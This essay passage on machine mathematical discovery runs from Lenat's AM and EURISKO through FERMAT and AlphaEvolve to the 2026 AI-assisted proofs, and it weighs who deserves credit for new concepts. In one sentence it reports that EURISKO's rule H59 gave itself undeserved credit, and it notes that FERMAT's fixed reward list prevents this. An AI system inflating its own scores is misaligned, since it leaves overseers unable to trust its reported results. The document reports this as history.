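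But Lenat had written the rules that produced AM's reasons and the functions that rated them. In effect, his opinion of this idea conflicted with his own general standards, which AM applied more consistently than he did. This is a real contribution, like that of a good student who takes a teacher's advice further than the teacher would. Boden wrote that the ultimate vindication of machine creativity would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed or repelled people, but which could persuade them that the ideas were valuable. AM came close to this once, with Lenat alone. It supplied the idea and the reasons, but he was persuaded largely by what he found when he worked on the idea himself.

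On balance, the argument from hindsight defeats the claim that AM originated the concept of prime numbers, its most famous result, but not the same claim about maximally divisible numbers. Even there, it shows how much of the groundwork Lenat had already laid.

### Dividing the credit

Lenat and AM share the credit even for that one idea. Lenat wrote the rule about extreme cases. AM applied it, kept exploring the resulting concept when he would have dropped it, and found a regularity in how these numbers factor. Lenat then developed a small theory of them by hand. He acknowledged that people had to finish developing all of AM's best ideas, and thought such programs might ultimately work in this kind of partnership.

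He gave an example in which a program deserved even less credit. While lecturing on how his geometry program might prove a theorem about isosceles triangles, Gelernter thought of a neat new proof himself. The program had inspired the proof without proving anything. Saying that a program "led to" new mathematics may mean only that it inspired someone in this way, so it is more informative to state who proposed the definition, who decided to pursue it, and who established the results. AM proposed the definition of maximally divisible numbers and chose to pursue it against Lenat's inclination. Lenat then established the results, though Ramanujan had studied these numbers before either of them.

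### Did AM have the concept of number?

All this assumes that AM's concepts were about mathematics. Haase thought that Lenat had supplied part of the meaning of AM's bags of Ts by naming them "Numbers". A skeptic can go further and say that AM only manipulated symbols and that the concept of number was entirely in Lenat's head.

AM's numbers were bags of Ts, but that is not a good reason for doubt. Mathematicians often define the whole numbers as sets, and there are several ways to do it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1965 that nothing in arithmetic favors one of these definitions over another. The objects only need to relate to each other in the right way, and bags of Ts do.

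AM's route to numbers was also surprisingly close to Gottlob Frege's philosophical account of them. Frege held in 1884 that two collections have the same number exactly when one can pair off their members with none left over. Once AM had dropped the comparison of elements from its test for equal lists, the test simply went through both lists in step and checked that they ran out together, which is pairing off. Canonize's requirement that two bags get the same standard object exactly when they pass this test has the same form as Frege's principle. AM produced this structure without understanding it, before Lenat supplied the name.

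Someone who has the concept of number can also use its structure to count things other than numerals and reason from the result. AM did some of this when it defined a prime as a number with exactly two divisors, since the definition uses 2 to count the members of a set of divisors. If AM's "2" had been a meaningless label, this definition would not have picked out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

Some familiar tests would be too easy for a program. Jean Piaget, from whom Lenat took the word "prenumerical", showed young children two matching rows of counters and then spread one row out. Children who said the longer row now had more counters did not yet have a stable idea of number. AM would never make this mistake, but only because its lists had no spacing.

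A better test would be whether AM could use arithmetic to learn something about a collection without counting it. Anyone who understands numbers can work out that three apples and four pears make seven pieces of fruit without putting them in one bowl and counting. For AM, the corresponding conjecture would be that joining two lists always produces a list whose length is the sum of their lengths. AM could express this in one of its stock forms, as a claim that two operations are the same. The conjecture is trivial for bags of Ts, because AM adds by joining them, but it is informative for lists of anything else.

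An experimenter could try this on the recovered code. They would replace every mathematical name with an arbitrary one and make no comments during the run, to rule out help from Lenat's vocabulary. They would also add new objects, such as the sides of polygons, with no rules for counting them. If AM proposed the conjecture and used it to calculate the size of a combined collection of these objects from the sizes of its parts, it would have the concept of number, as far as its behavior could show. If it could add bags of Ts but had to count each new collection from scratch, AM had arithmetic on Ts, and Lenat supplied the connection between Ts and the number of anything else.

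## New concepts from learned systems

Lenat wrote both the rules that produced AM's concepts and the functions that rated them. Newer systems learn part of this work from data, usually with the help of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and code. These systems alter programs far better than AM did, and they can prove theorems. There is much less evidence that they can recognize a new concept worth having.

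### Learning what counts as interesting

Minimo, a program from 2024, trained a neural network to pose and prove conjectures, aiming for ones it could only just prove. But it could use only the definitions it started with, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*.

Their own system, FERMAT, also makes definitions. It treats theory formation as a game and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which moves to make. The position in the game is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far. Nine kinds of move make a definition, four make a conjecture, and two use an automatic prover, Z3, to try to prove or refute a conjecture. AM had no prover, although the paper describes it as proving conjectures.

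The rules for making definitions follow HR's, and each definition has a formula, a Python program for testing cases, and stored examples and non-examples, much like AM's facets. With three of the rules, a program can run Lenat's chain from counting to divisors forwards:

| Rule | What it does | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapIterate | Repeats a function | Counting on by one | Addition |
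| MapIterate | Repeats a function | Addition | Multiplication |
| Exists | Asks whether some value works | x × z = y, for some z | x divides y |
| Size | Counts the cases that work | x divides y | How many divisors y has |

In one experiment the program started with only zero, counting on by one, and equality. It found all four of these results.

The program earns a point only when a move produces something on a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 items about a finite field, here a number system with 27 elements. Most moves earn nothing, so the program needs another way to measure its progress. It uses an interestingness measure, a short Python function that scores each item in the context of the theory so far. A fixed procedure then uses the scores to choose moves.

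AM's Worths and rated reasons served the same purpose as these measures, but here a language model writes them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reads the highest-scoring measures and writes new versions. Each new version guides 16 runs, and the points from those runs determine whether it is kept. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind, FunSearch, and their own variation, EvoAbstract, which also saves useful pieces of the best measures for reuse in later versions.

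The table gives the average number of listed items a program found in one run of up to a minute, from three starting points.

| Measure | Counting | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Five of HR's measures, weighted equally | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| HR's comprehensibility alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Written by GPT-4o without feedback | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
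| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Without feedback, GPT-4o's measures did little better on average than random moves, although it is a larger model than the one that wrote the evolved measures and had surely been trained on some number theory. The improvement therefore came mainly from testing. The saved pieces of code made little difference to the scores. In arithmetic, EvoAbstract led FunSearch by 1.57 items, while its own results had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

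An interestingness measure is a heuristic, and Lenat had wanted EURISKO to improve its own heuristics in this way. FERMAT has two advantages over EURISKO: each measure is a short program with a single job, and its points come from a list it can't alter, so it can't give itself undeserved credit, as EURISKO's rule H59 did.

The list is also the main weakness. It contains only known mathematics, so a new concept gets no reward, however good it is. If FERMAT had defined the maximally divisible numbers and the textbook list didn't include them, the program would have learned not to spend time on them. Lenat may have chosen rules that led back to the primes without quite meaning to, whereas FERMAT rewards its program for finding them. In Ritchie's terms, it rewards the share of the inspiring set that a program reproduces. FERMAT uses the same list to train and score the measures, so the results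 don't show how well a measure would do on mathematics it was not trained to find.

Even by this standard, the best average was about 13% of the number theory list. From basic arithmetic the program reached powers and primes, but by then the network was so large that the program could do little with the primes. The learned measures also overrated equality, which was useful at the start but later produced many redundant statements. AM's rules about collections had likewise worked well in early arithmetic but badly with later concepts such as twin primes. People still wrote all the rules for making definitions, and Tsoukalas and colleagues list inventing such rules automatically as an open problem, as it was for Lenat in 1976.

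### Changing programs to raise a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of loop to look for better algorithms and mathematical objects. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The system then repeats three steps:

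1. It picks some of the better programs it has so far.
2. A language model rewrites parts of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the system keeps the best ones, with enough variety that it doesn't get stuck on one approach.

A small made-up problem shows how this works. The task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 0 to 8 with no three evenly spaced. The evaluator returns the count, or zero if any three are evenly spaced. A simple starting program goes through the numbers in order and keeps each one that causes no conflict. It keeps 0, 1, 3 and 4 and scores 4. Suppose the language model changes the order so that the program works inward from both ends, trying 0, 8, 1, 7 and so on. The program now keeps 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8 and scores 5, which is the maximum.

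*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve is especially good at problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property. AM also had a rule about extreme cases, but used it to define new concepts, whereas AlphaEvolve starts with a quantity that someone has already chosen to maximize or minimize.

| | AM | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Definitions of concepts | Programs that build or search for an object |
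| What makes the changes | Rules that Lenat wrote | A language model |
| What judges the results | Rating functions meant for any topic | An evaluator that a person writes for one problem |

Lenat and Brown argued that AM's changes to its Lisp definitions worked because the definitions were so short and so close to mathematics. A language model probably depends less on this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes such models as "mutation operators" with knowledge of the subject, and a model trained on a lot of code can change several lines together so that they still fit. Changes of this kind might not ruin EURISKO's page-long rules, as random changes did.

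The more important difference is that AM's discoveries were the new definitions it made by changing old ones, whereas AlphaEvolve's are whatever its modified programs build. In the small example, somebody might look at the winning code, wonder why working from both ends helps, and develop a theory about it. AlphaEvolve keeps the trick because of its score and doesn't need to explain it. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes people checking the numbers in AlphaEvolve's output and working out the missing arguments.

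People also help define the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They typically learned what to ask for by seeing how the system handled their earlier requests. This is a larger contribution than Lenat's occasional choice of a task for AM.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that a method like this works only where someone can write an evaluator. People can write one for algorithms, code and formal proofs. Nobody has one for whether a definition is worth having, and FERMAT's textbook list is a makeshift substitute.

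### The proofs of late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model therefore had very little guidance while working on a problem, but it didn't choose the problems.

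One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than those from standard methods is as hard as finding the best one. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

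Proofs in this area often rely on a code that writes a short message very redundantly, so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few places. In the standard "long code", the message "second of three" becomes a table of the second digit in every three-digit string of 0s and 1s. With the strings in order from 000 to 111, the table is 00110011. A noise test picks a string at random, flips each digit with a small probability, and compares the table's entries for the original and altered strings. If the probability is 10%, the entries in this table differ 10% of the time. In a table that records whether each string has an odd number of 1s, they differ about 24% of the time, so the test can distinguish a valid table from the odd-number table.

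Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Her husband published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She described the code as a recursive construction unlike the long code or the well-known short code, and thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

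This is the best evidence so far that a machine has introduced an important new mathematical concept. Moshkovitz is an expert with nothing to gain from flattering the model, and a major theorem depends on the code. Still, people had already worked out that a proof of this sort could use a code and a noise test, so the model filled a role they had created.

A second case from the same release suggests that a theorem can be very important without containing a very new idea. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that these zeros all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call the result unprecedented, but on its originality they quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper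 containing the proof proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that survive a series of exclusions, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and two of the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. In this case a person took part throughout. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

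The suggestion concerned a method that Sergei Stepanov had devised for a related problem. The method shows that a set of points is small by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point in the set. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts m times, there can be at most d/m points. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 2)² has degree 4 and two zeros, each counted twice. Repeated zeros can be recognized by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

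Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both well known, and Alpöge wanted to bring the method to whole numbers. Claude contributed the idea that such a long chain could stand in for repeated zeros. Boden would probably have called this a very good combination of familiar ideas.

| Result | Who posed the problem | What was new, and whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot | A recursive code, from OpenAI's model |
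| No zeta zeros above 7/8 | Bernhard Riemann, in a stronger form | A sieve and a way to join two methods, from OpenAI's model |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | The overall approach, from Alpöge, and the long chain, from Claude |

### Have mathematicians reused the ideas?

A concept that helps with one proof might never be useful again, so the natural next test is whether it gets reused, though it is early to apply that test. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the October proofs yet, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Gasarch (2026) mentions in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, had Claude write a clearer version. Gasarch joked that AI, unlike most mathematicians, was "merely combining known ideas" and writing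 them up badly. He also expected people to produce readable and enlightening accounts eventually.

The Riemann proof was even harder to learn from at first. Alpöge released it as computer code instead of a traditional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), and the code ran to about 17 million lines. People wanted to understand it, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Jack Thorne's talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

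As early signs of reuse, Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up to the zeta result and to four other papers in OpenAI's release that cite it. They also note that the model's solution to another famous problem, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, depends on two more new results from the release. The model can therefore use its own results in later work, which is roughly what Haase asked of a discovery program. But these results are mostly theorems, and we can learn little about the concepts in a proof from the use of its theorem. Alpöge's result also implies the one about 7/8, so only the new sieve might still be useful in later work.

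Alpöge recognized an argument in the October release as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and his own proof is a version of the method with them. He doesn't say how much seeing that argument helped him, but if it did, a machine's idea contributed to a much larger result within seven weeks.

In his update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expresses no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups of papers could do new things with them. This forecast is reasonable, since a code that settled the Unique Games Conjecture would probably have other uses.

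### Inventing a tool and choosing a subject

A concept invented to solve someone else's problem can still be a full discovery. Around 1830, Évariste Galois introduced groups to determine which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with roots. Others had worked on that question for generations, but mathematicians don't consider groups a lesser discovery because of it.

By Lenat's working definition, a program discovers a concept if it picks the concept out and rates it worth investigating for good reasons. The new code seems to meet this definition, since the model defined it and built a long proof on it, and a proof is a better reason than any AM had for its concepts. How the model arrived at the idea is less clear. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, and Leech and colleagues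 found prompts for only ten of the results. Lenat wanted to rule out that a user had guided AM to a discovery, and ruling that out for the new code would require a fuller record than OpenAI has published.

So the case for real origination is good, but it covers only part of what AM attempted. AM had no problem to solve. It had to select numbers with two divisors for study before it had found any use for them. In the proofs of 2026, an idea could be judged largely by whether it brought the proof closer. More than 3,600 of OpenAI's problems produced no published result, and the model presumably made up definitions while working on those too. Some of these definitions may be excellent, but nobody is likely to look at them without a finished proof that uses them.

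The later results fit the same pattern. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that certain formulas of algebra need very large circuits, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The two proofs establish different bounds and came out on the same day, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The companies' models converged because people had posed the problem decades earlier. It's hard to imagine them independently inventing the same new field on the same day.

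The models may still be able to choose a subject. A long proof requires many smaller choices about what to define and which statements to try, and a system that makes those well may also do well without a set problem, but hardly anyone has tested this.

### Predicting which definitions will matter

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on mathematical taste. Gangloff studied Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, whose contributors list the main results of each file. Gangloff tried to predict which theorems they would list, using only information available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of its statement and the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on.

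Given one listed theorem and one unlisted theorem from the same branch of mathematics, a simple statistical model ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several recent systems measure interest by a single quantity, such as the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. That ratio alone was right 69% of the time. Adding data on how often later theorems used a result did not improve the full model.

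For definitions, the picture was very different. Contributors had listed 2,735 of the library's 43,306 handwritten definitions as main ones.

| Basis for the prediction | Theorems | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| What one can know at the start | 78% | 61% |
| Later use | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's opinion | 76% | 55% |

Gangloff concluded that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. A test on the library's history confirmed that the form of a definition doesn't predict how much it will be used. Primes and refactorable numbers present this difficulty because both are two steps from "a divides n" and look equally promising at that point.

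The learned weights also favored theorems that rest on a long chain of earlier results. HR's comprehensibility measure instead rewarded short derivations, yet it was the best of the handwritten measures in FERMAT. This is probably because FERMAT's list came from an introductory textbook, where most of the good material is close to the starting point. A program that kept preferring short derivations would have trouble getting beyond that material.

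Another of Gangloff's experiments more closely resembles AM's everyday work, in which the program constantly had to choose between closely related concepts, such as primes, odd primes and numbers with three divisors. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write duller variants of each. The statistical model at first picked the real theorem in 62% of cases, against 26% for guessing, but it was relying on the surrounding text, which people had written to lead up to the theorem they kept. Without that text, it picked the real theorem in 33% of cases, against 21% for guessing, and this small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant.

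These results have limits. Gangloff tested language models from 2024, and the systems behind the proofs of 2026 are far stronger and may be better at judging which definitions matter. A contributor's list of main definitions is also a modest standard, because it records what matters in one file, not what changed a subject. Even later use, which is known only in hindsight, scored just 68% against it.

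Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. AM did something like this when it adjusted Worths during a run, but without proofs it could test a concept only weakly. A system that can prove hard theorems could test a new definition much better.

Such a trial wouldn't have to wait for mathematicians to take an interest. A researcher could ask a strong model for new definitions without giving it a problem, then run two copies of a proving system on the same large collection of open questions, giving only one copy the definitions. If that copy solved more questions or found shorter proofs, the definitions would have proved useful. The researcher would need to choose the questions after the model had finished, so that the definitions and questions couldn't be tailored to each other.
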